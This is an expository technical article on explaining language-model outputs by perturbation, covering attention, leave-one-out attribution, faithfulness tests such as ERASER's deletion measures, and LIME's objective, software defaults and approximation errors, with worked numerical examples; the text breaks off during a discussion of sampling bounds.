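# Explaining language models by perturbation: LIME, its approximations, and perturbing the model's internal state

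## Language models, attribution and perturbation

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Attribution methods try to explain an output by scoring how much each part of the input influenced it. Many of them use perturbation, which means they change something, run the model again and record how the output changes. LIME, a widely used example, deletes random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. Other methods leave the text alone and change quantities inside the model while it runs. This raises the question of whether to measure a word's influence by changing the text or by changing what the model computes from it.

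### From text to next-token probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; some models split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age". The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. Attention, the operation that links tokens to one another, does not by itself account for word order, so the original transformer adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position. Later models often mark position in other ways.

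The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for a token position at a given layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to the hidden state. For each token position, an attention block computes a vector from the hidden states at that position and the earlier ones, and adds it to the position's hidden state. A feed-forward network then computes another vector from that position's hidden state alone, and adds that too.

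After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

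Feed-forward networks process each position separately, so a word early in a prompt can affect a prediction at the end only through attention. This is why several of the internal methods intervene on attention.

### Attention

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original design). Each head multiplies the hidden state at position *i* by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at one position and the key at another determine how strong the link between them is. The value is what passes along the link. In symbols:

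$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight the softmax computes from it, and $o_i$ is the head's weighted sum of values, which passes through one more learned matrix to the hidden state at position *i*. Each key vector has $d_k$ components. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, vectors with more components would tend to give larger scores, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$.

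The sums stop at *i* because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. Implementations enforce this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. For example, if a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the last score to minus infinity raises the other two weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, because the weights always sum to one.

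Attention weights are unreliable as attributions, even though the model already computes them and they seem to show what it used. A weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. Also, above the first layer, the hidden state at the position of "not" already contains information from the words before it, so a large weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the word "not" had a large influence.

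### Scoring the parts of an input

An attribution gives each part of the input, such as a token, word or sentence, a score for how much it influenced a given output. Most attribution work on text explains one output at a time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call this local interpretability and contrast it with global interpretability, which describes a model's behavior across an entire dataset. A local score for "not" in one film review may not apply to "not" in another.

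Covert and colleagues also showed that 26 existing explanation methods, including LIME, all simulate the removal of a feature and see what changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behavior of the model they measure, and how they summarize the measurements as a score. They follow the logic of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for a single circumstance.

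The simplest score of this kind is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when one part of the input goes and the rest stays:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where *x* is the full input, $x_{-i}$ is the input without part *i*, and *f* is some number read off the model. A mask is a convenient way to write down which parts stay: a list with a one for each part kept and a zero for each part removed. The leave-one-out effect uses masks with a single zero. Other methods use masks with many.

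For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, *f* can be the probability of the predicted class. Choosing *f* is harder for generated text because each output token is a separate prediction. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one. In *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) let the user pick one output token and see the scores for that token alone. In one of their examples, they wrote by hand both the start of a sentence and its continuation, "but, for HF language models, it is even better". The strongest influence on the model's prediction of "models" is the word "language" just before it.

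To explain a whole answer with one number, researchers usually take the target log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output under study. For an answer $y$ of *M* tokens this is a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

After each perturbation, the experimenter feeds the model the original answer token by token and records the probability of each token, rather than letting the model write a new answer. Suppose a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 with the full prompt. Their product is 0.2, and its natural logarithm is −1.61. If deleting one word lowers the first probability to 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged, the logarithm falls to −2.30. The leave-one-out effect is 0.69, which means the deletion halved the probability of the answer. Very small effects may be unreliable. Shilpika, Graziani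 and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that repeated runs of an identical prompt on graphics processors can give slightly different log-probabilities.

"Removing" a word can mean several things. Deleting it shifts every later word to a new position. Another option is to replace it with a neutral placeholder, but some models don't have one. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers have used the token that marks the end of a text instead. Shilpika and colleagues average the probability of the answer over every token in the vocabulary that could have taken the word's place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt, and compare that average with the probability under the actual token. This comes closest to measuring what the token's identity contributed, but it requires a pass through the whole vocabulary for each token scored. A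 negative score means the actual token made the answer less likely than the alternatives would have on average.

A harder difficulty is that words act together. Take two toy functions that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use in *Normalized AOPC*. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1:

$$f_3 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$$

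In $f_3$, setting any single input to zero does not change the output, because its partner is enough to maintain it. All four leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, even though the output depends entirely on these four inputs. A prompt that states the same fact twice can behave like this. In $f_4$, the effects are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to twice the output. No list of four scores can fully describe either function, because it treats the contributions as separate and additive, while the inputs in these functions interact.

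### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how well it matches what drives the model's output. People who look at a highlighted review can tell at once whether the highlights seem plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two properties and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will act on it.

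Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights mark the correct answers, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the model.

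They also think no explanation can be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's "real" reasons directly and so every measure is a proxy.

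### The deletion test

The most common proxy for attributions is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the output falls. If the attribution has found what the model relied on, the fall should be large. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the supporting evidence, calls this measure comprehensiveness. It also uses a reverse test, sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-scoring parts and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

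Removing parts one after another and averaging the falls gives a single figure, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its } i \text{ highest-ranked parts})\big]$$

DeYoung and colleagues used a version of the deletion test that removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. On film reviews, removing tokens in the order of their attention weights lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.187 for LIME's order and 0.058 for random order. Yet the attention weights agreed better with the evidence that people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of overlap against 0.280 for LIME. LIME beat attention on the deletion test in all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with people in five. These results clearly separate plausibility from faithfulness, though some of LIME's lead may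 arise because both LIME and the test work by deleting words.

The size of a deletion score also depends on the model, even when the attribution is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear functions of four inputs, where the true contributions are the coefficients. With contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the inputs in the correct order produces cumulative falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. With contributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, and the second score is higher only because the function depends on fewer inputs. The spread is wider in real language models. On one dataset, the best score that any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A deletion score can therefore be used to compare two attribution methods on the same model and input, but it is a poor way to compare models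 unless it is rescaled by the best and worst possible scores.

Even on a single model, the result depends on how much text is left. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some versions of the test let one method keep more of the input than another, which alone can improve its score. For generated text, the model's prior knowledge can also affect the result. In experiments on biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the highest-ranked sentences had only a limited effect for any method, since models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training.

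Sun also lists a more basic limit of these tests. Text with words deleted may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model ordinarily handles. When deleting a word lowers the output, part of the drop may therefore come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of that word. Any attribution method that deletes text has the same problem, so the deletion test cannot settle it.

### Changing the text or changing the computation

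An experimenter's access to the model determines what they can change. A black-box method only submits inputs and observes outputs. A white-box method reads or changes the internals, such as the hidden states and attention scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts a grey zone between the two, which includes access to the model's probabilities for each generated token. Computing the target log-probability requires at least this level of access, which a chatbot that returns only text does not provide. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine has it.

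With black-box access, one can only change the text. Such an experiment is easy to describe, since it compares the answer's probability with and without a word. But deleting a word removes its meaning, shifts the position of neighboring words, and may break the sentence's grammar, and the measured change in probability combines all of these effects.

With white-box access, an experimenter can leave every word in place and cut or alter the information that flows from one of them, for instance by reducing how much other positions attend to it. Although the sentence stays intact, this may not measure the word's influence more directly than perturbing the input does. An altered hidden state can be as far from anything the model normally computes as a mangled sentence is from ordinary prose. By the upper layers, the hidden states of neighboring words may also already contain information from the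 word, and cutting the links to the word's own position doesn't remove it.

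## How LIME fits a local surrogate

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a black-box method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. A classifier's behavior over all possible inputs may be too complicated to summarize, but a simple formula may approximate it well enough near one input. LIME fits such a formula, called a local surrogate, and presents it as the explanation.

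### Words as zeros and ones

The surrogate's inputs must be things people recognize, so that they can understand it. Many classifiers use features that people can't interpret, such as the numbers in a word's embedding. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish the model's features from the "interpretable representation" used in the explanation. For text, this representation is a mask with one entry for each distinct word, and every entry is one for the original text. For images, each entry represents a patch of similar neighboring pixels, and setting it to zero turns the patch grey.

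This choice limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of patches can explain that prediction, because the tone covers the whole picture. Similarly, a list of the words present in a text cannot show that "not" mattered because it came just before "bad".

### The objective

Let *z* be a mask, $x_z$ the text that remains under it, and $f(x_z)$ the model's output for that text, usually a class probability. The surrogate *g* is a linear function of the mask:

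$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i$$

Here *d* is the number of distinct words, and the coefficient $w_i$ is LIME's attribution for word *i*. The constant $w_0$ is the surrogate's prediction for a text with no words left. (The 2016 paper leaves it out of the formula, but the software fits one.)

LIME chooses the surrogate that minimizes the sum of two costs:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

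*G* is the family of allowed surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees and rule lists as alternatives, but used only linear models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the original text, and Ω measures how complex *g* is. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(x_z) - g(z)\big]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

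The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is the proximity kernel, *D* is a distance between the original and the perturbed text, and σ is the bandwidth. An error at distance zero counts in full, an error at one bandwidth counts 0.37 as much, and an error at two bandwidths counts only 0.02 as much. The kernel makes the surrogate local by allowing a poor fit on texts that have lost most of their words.

For text, Ω sets a strict limit on the explanation's length. It is zero if at most *K* words have non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. A linear model with hundreds of coefficients is mathematically simple, but it is too long for anyone to understand as an explanation.

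### The algorithm

With the objective fixed, LIME explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Pick at random how many words to keep, then pick that many words at random. This gives a mask.
2. Run the model on the remaining text and record its output.
3. Compute the mask's weight from the proximity kernel.
4. Repeat until there are *N* masks, each with an output and a weight.
5. Choose *K* words and fit their coefficients to these data.

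The last step is hard to do exactly. For a text with 100 distinct words there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them, and each would need its own fit. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut that they call K-LASSO. The Lasso is a form of least squares that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients:

$$\min_w \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(x_z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

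If λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, words enter the model, roughly in order of how much they improve the fit. K-LASSO lowers λ until the model has *K* words. It then discards the Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and refits the model on those *K* words by least squares without the penalty.

LIME's running time depends on the number of masks and the speed of the model, because the model runs once for each mask. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 masks took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees, here 1,000). It took around ten minutes to explain one image prediction by Google's Inception neural network.

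### What the software does by default

Most people who use LIME run Ribeiro's Python package, which differs from the published algorithm. According to its documentation, the package by default uses 5,000 samples, cosine distance, ridge regression and ten words to explain a text. To remove a word, it deletes every occurrence. Users can instead have each position scored separately, and the package then replaces the deleted word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ".

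The package offers K-LASSO but does not use it by default. If the user asks for six words or fewer, it adds words one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

In the LIME source code, each mask is drawn by picking the number of words to delete uniformly between one and *d*, then picking which words to delete. On average, this deletes slightly more than half of the words. The unaltered text appears only once, as the first of the 5,000 samples.

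Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors. When one of them is the original list of ones, it depends only on how many words remain. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau derive the weight of a mask that keeps *k* of the *d* words:

$$D = 1 - \sqrt{k/d}, \qquad \pi = e^{-D^2/(2\nu^2)}, \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

The factor of two comes from the code taking the square root of the published kernel. With these settings, a text that has lost half its words still gets about half the original's weight, so the neighborhood is broad. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change the coefficients.

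Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty makes little difference here because, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the loss grows with the number of samples, while the penalty grows only with the number of words. With 5,000 samples and a text of a few dozen distinct words, the loss far outweighs the penalty.

Other packages use the name LIME for rather different calculations. ELI5, another Python library, also draws 5,000 samples but fits a logistic regression and uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight. Captum's *Lime*, written for PyTorch, keeps or removes each part independently with equal probability. Its documentation lists a default of 25 samples and a Lasso with a penalty of 1.0. That penalty is too strong for explaining a probability, because it makes every coefficient zero. The Lasso gives nonzero coefficients only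 when the covariance between some zero-or-one entry and the output exceeds the penalty, and for a probability that covariance cannot exceed 0.25. Anyone reporting a LIME result should therefore name the package and its settings.

### A worked example

A made-up classifier gives the probability that a review is positive. For the review "not bad film", that probability is 0.8 when "not" and "bad" are both present, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.5 with neither. The word "film" has no effect. Three words have only eight possible masks, so we can use them all instead of sampling. The table lists the masks with the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted with equal weight on all eight.

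| Mask (not, bad, film) | Remaining text | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | not bad film | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | not film | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 1 | bad film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | film | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (no words) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In these eight masks, each word is present in four and absent in four, independently of the others. The least-squares coefficient of a word is then just the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. For "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and for "film" it is also 0. The constant is 0.3, so the surrogate is

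$$g(z) = 0.3 + 0.3\,z_{\text{not}}$$

For the full review the surrogate predicts 0.6, while the model gives 0.8. It is off by 0.2 on all the other masks too.

The coefficient for "bad" is zero even though the classifier uses the word. Adding "bad" raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent, so the two effects cancel in the average. The leave-one-out effects, which compare only with the full review, are 0.7 for "not", 0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "film". Both sets of numbers are correct, but the leave-one-out effect measures a word's effect in this review, while the coefficient measures its average effect over many versions of the review with words removed.

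The surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is only 0.36, which is some reason to be cautious about the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of this kind because a model can be strongly non-linear even close to the input. The package computes $R^2$ for every explanation.

This fit weights all masks equally, but LIME's sampling and kernel do not. For a three-word text, the package deletes one, two or three words equally often, so a third of the samples are empty texts. The kernel gives a weight of about 0.76 to a text missing one word, 0.24 to a text missing two and almost nothing to an empty one. With these proportions and weights, least squares gives coefficients of about 0.37 for "not", 0.07 for "bad" and −0.14 for "film", and a prediction of 0.53 for the full review.

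So "film", which has no effect, gets a larger coefficient than "bad". This is because the full review is only one of the 5,000 samples. In nearly all the other samples that contain both "not" and "bad", "film" is missing, so the fit attributes part of the high probability to its absence. $R^2$ still rises to about 0.64 because the package computes it on the same weighted samples, in which the full review counts for little. A three-word review is an extreme case. In a longer text, many masks keep "not", "bad" and "film" together, so the distortion should be much smaller.

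### The original experiments

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of the time: logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbors, support vector machines and random forests. None of these generates text, and most of them treated a document as an unordered collection of words. Deleting a word still left an ordinary input, which made LIME easier to apply to these classifiers than to a language model.

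"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness most directly on models whose workings were known. The data were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and the models were logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. The test measured what share of those words appeared in LIME's ten-word explanations, each fitted with 15,000 samples. The average was over 90 percent for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential word, then the next, did substantially worse on decision trees, because changing one word often has no effect on a tree's output. These results are good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple classifier uses. They don't show that the coefficients had the right size or sign, and the test didn't penalize explanations for including wrong words, because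 it measured only recall.

Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing the coefficients in a simulation of trust. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, then checked whether removing those features changed each prediction and whether the surrogate predicted the same change. LIME scored best for all four classifiers on both datasets, but the rules put the greedy method at a disadvantage. Its lists had no coefficients, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever a marked word appeared in the list, however little that word mattered.

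LIME can uncover a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words, as it did with a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was 94 percent accurate on posts from the same collection that it had not trained on. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier could therefore do well by relying on the word, although these counts don't show how much "Posting" contributed to that one prediction.

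A post in the LIME repository describes a more exact check, on a random forest trained on the same two newsgroups. The forest gave one document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME's coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability by their sum, to 0.31, and the actual result was close. This tests the coefficients' predictions, which few of the 2016 experiments did, but it covers only one document, which the developers chose.

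Ribeiro and colleagues tested the newsgroup classifier on other text by collecting 819 web pages for each class. It got only 57.3 percent of them right, when guessing would get 50. They trained another version after removing many of the words that would not generalize, and it scored 69.0 percent. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original scored 94.0 percent and the cleaned version 88.6, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

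They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw explanations of at most six words for six posts, with 100 workers in each version of the experiment. The workers were good at picking the better classifier, and LIME's explanations helped them more than the greedy method's did. This shows that the explanations were useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg later argued that better decisions do not establish faithfulness. The workers also relied heavily on their own sense of which words belong to religion.

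Workers also improved the worse classifier by marking words for removal. In the first round, ten workers marked words, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained a separate version of the classifier on each worker's choices. Five new workers then did the same for each version, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose. This improvement is better evidence about the model than the workers' choice between classifiers, since removing words that the model did not use would not have helped. But it is evidence about the classifier as a whole, and a word can matter to a classifier in general without affecting a particular prediction.

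In the last experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without it. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

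The experimenters knew the explanation was right in this case because they had built the fault into the classifier and confirmed it on other photographs. The students' change of mind is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Highlighted snow would probably have convinced the students even if the classifier had been using something else.

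### How far an explanation reaches

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell where an explanation stops applying. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin themselves pointed out in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) that a linear explanation, even if it is locally faithful, does not show how large the local region is. A reader who learns that "not" has a coefficient of 0.3 in "not bad film" may expect "not" to make "not good film" more positive as well.

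*Anchors* (2018), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, proposes an alternative to the linear surrogate called an "anchor", a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, however the rest of the input changes. For the review in the worked example, the rule would be that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier predicts "positive". This rule captures the interaction that the linear surrogate averaged away, and it makes clear when it applies. In the paper's user study, people predicted a model's behavior on new inputs more precisely and with less effort from such rules than from linear explanations.

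## Why random deletion gives only approximate attributions

A LIME coefficient is an average of a word's effect over many shortened versions of the text, and it can differ from the word's effect in the full text for three reasons. A linear surrogate cannot represent interactions between words, the kernel's bandwidth changes how much each shortened text counts, and LIME runs the model on only a random sample of these texts. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error. A language model may also handle texts with missing words worse than complete ones, but all three problems would remain even if it handled both equally well.

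### What a coefficient estimates

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, under the default settings of LIME's text package and without the selection of *K* words, the coefficients converge to a fixed vector as the number of masks grows. A single run of LIME gives a noisy estimate of this vector, which depends on the model, the text and the bandwidth, but not on the random seed.

The exact formula is long. It becomes much simpler when the kernel is so wide that all masks count equally and the text has many distinct words:

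$$w_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}]$ is the model's mean output over the masks that keep word *j*, and the second term is the average of this quantity over all *d* words. A word gets a large coefficient if the output tends to be higher when that word is kept than when a typical word is kept.

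The factor of 3 comes from the way the package draws masks. If a model returns 1 when word *j* is present and 0 otherwise, its mean output is 1 over the masks that keep *j* and about 2/3 over the masks that keep some other word. The second mean is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because the package first draws how many words to delete, so a mask that keeps one word probably keeps many. The two means differ by 1/3, and multiplying this difference by 3 gives the correct coefficient of 1.

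The approximation leaves out terms of size 1/*d*, so it does not describe small coefficients well. Even with the exact formula, Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that a word the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, although the corresponding result holds for LIME on tabular data. In short texts, such a word can get a nonzero coefficient. For example, under the package's default settings, "film" got a coefficient of about −0.14 in "not bad film".

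The coefficients are also additive. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations. But additivity applies only to the number *f* that LIME explains. If *f* is a probability, there is no simple rule for converting its coefficients into those for the probability's logarithm.

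For one common kind of linear model, the formula has a particularly simple result. The model first gives each word a frequency score, which is the word's count in the document multiplied by a factor that is larger for words that few documents contain. It then rescales these scores so that their squares add up to one. If the model multiplies each score $\phi_j$ by a weight $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results, then with a wide kernel

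$$w_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

The factor differs from 1 because of the rescaling. Deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain, by about 22 percent on average, so the model is linear in the scores but not quite linear in the mask. Since every word gets the same factor, the coefficients still have the right ranking and relative sizes. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, and the coefficients matched the formula well at the default bandwidth of 0.25. At 0.05 the formula overestimated them, which is unsurprising because it assumes an infinitely wide kernel.

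### Words that act together

Most models are further from linear than this. The made-up classifier for "not bad film" has an interaction, which is easiest to see when its four outputs are written as one formula:

$$f = 0.5 - 0.1\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.8\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}}$$

A linear surrogate has no product term. With equal weight on all eight masks, its closest approximation to $z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}}$ is $\tfrac12 z_{\text{not}} + \tfrac12 z_{\text{bad}} - \tfrac14$, so each word receives half of the 0.8. This gives coefficients of −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 for "bad". The leave-one-out effects are 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", because deleting either word from the full review removes the whole 0.8.

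The surrogate leaves out the term $0.8\,(z_{\text{not}}-\tfrac12)(z_{\text{bad}}-\tfrac12)$, which is either 0.2 or −0.2 on every mask. More samples would not reduce this misfit, because the surrogate is already the best linear fit.

Averaging over many masks can also be an advantage. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. LIME gives all three words positive coefficients. For a long review and a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas put these at about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. In 100 runs with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME's coefficients agreed closely with the exact predictions for the default bandwidth.

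So LIME finds the right words here, but its coefficients aren't enough to recover the rule. A model that added 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words would have the same coefficients. For a review with only "food" deleted, that model would return 0.4, while the tree would return 1.

### How the kernel changes the answer

Equal weights are only one possible choice. Suppose that each deleted word multiplies a mask's weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, which is the exponential kernel with the squared distance equal to the number of deleted words. Weighting all masks this way has the same effect as keeping each word independently with probability

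$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and giving every resulting mask equal weight. The closest linear function to the product is then $p\,z_{\text{not}} + p\,z_{\text{bad}} - p^2$, so the coefficients are $0.8p - 0.1$ for "not" and $0.8p - 0.4$ for "bad". The coefficient of "film" stays at zero.

| Bandwidth σ | Probability of keeping a word | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
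| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

As the kernel narrows, nearly all the weight moves to the full review and the reviews that lack a single word. The coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects, and the misfit stops mattering because the surrogate only has to match those few points. But there is then little reason to sample, because *d* + 1 runs of the model give the leave-one-out effects exactly for a text with *d* distinct words. A very narrow kernel would also give "food" a coefficient of zero in the decision tree example.

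Neither end of the table is more correct than the other. A user who runs LIME once with the default bandwidth gets a single number and can't tell how much it would change at a different bandwidth.

Changing the bandwidth can also change the sign of a word's coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in a Yelp review against the bandwidth. It was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the word counts in favor of the prediction at the default setting of 0.25 but against it with a somewhat narrower kernel. For the decision tree, however, changing the bandwidth from 0.05 to 0.35 altered the coefficients only slightly and did not change their order.

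### Sampling error

LIME cannot run the model on every mask of a long text, because the number of masks doubles with each additional word. It uses a random sample, and another sample would give somewhat different coefficients. In the three-word example, the size of this error is easy to calculate. If a program keeps or deletes each word with equal probability and weights the masks equally, the standard error of a coefficient from *n* masks is approximately

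$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the misfit}}{n \times \text{variance of } z_j}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{0.25\,n}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error for each of the three words is 0.08 with 25 masks, 0.04 with 100 and 0.006 with 5,000. With 25 masks, LIME would almost always rank "not" first, but whether "bad" or "film" came second would be random. This would still be true with 5,000 masks, because both coefficients converge to zero.

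If the model were exactly linear in the mask, the true coefficients would fit every output exactly, so least squares would find them from any sample with enough different masks to determine them. (Ridge regression would still shrink them a little.) A deterministic model adds no noise of its own, so the coefficients vary between runs only because the model isn't linear in the mask, and the best linear fit therefore depends on which masks were sampled.

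Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem gives a number of masks that is guaranteed to be enough for any model whose output stays between −*M* and *M*. To bring the whole vector of coefficients within ε of its limit, with a probability of at least 1 − η, the required number grows as

$$M^2\, d^{\,9}\, e^{10/\nu^2}\, \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

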